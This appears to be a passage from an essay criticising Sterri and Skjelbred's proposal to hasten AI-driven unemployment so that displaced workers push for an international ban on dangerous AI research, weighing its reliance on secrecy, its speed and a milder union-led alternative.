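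The anger could also do harm. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that unemployed experts might be more willing to misuse AI, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban less likely. They reply that slowing automation in advance would be difficult, and that a ban on using AI would let researchers keep building stronger systems until the ban collapsed. That is a real problem, but it also counts against their own plan. Workers who fear for their jobs want employers to stop using AI, and may have little interest in a model that a company keeps inside its laboratory. A government could satisfy them by restricting AI in workplaces while the most dangerous research continued.

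The plan also depends on secrecy, which is harder to keep now that the plan has been published in a journal. One group would have to speed up automation while another organised its victims, and the plan would fail if the victims found out.

The strategy may also be too slow. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies have to show investors profitable products along the way, so mass automation should come before the most dangerous models. Evidence from 2026 casts some doubt on this. Investors have paid for enormous data centres based on expected profits, and models learned to break into well-defended networks while unemployment was still about 4%. The main change in the labour market has been a slow decline in the hiring of young people, and Sterri and Skjelbred expect gradual change of this kind to divide workers.

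A milder version would not try to make things worse. Unions could campaign for help for displaced workers and for limits on dangerous research at the same time, and nobody would have to deceive them. The data-centre votes of November 2026 suggest that people will act against the AI industry even without mass unemployment, though restricting a building in one's own county is much easier than agreeing with China to stop a line of research.
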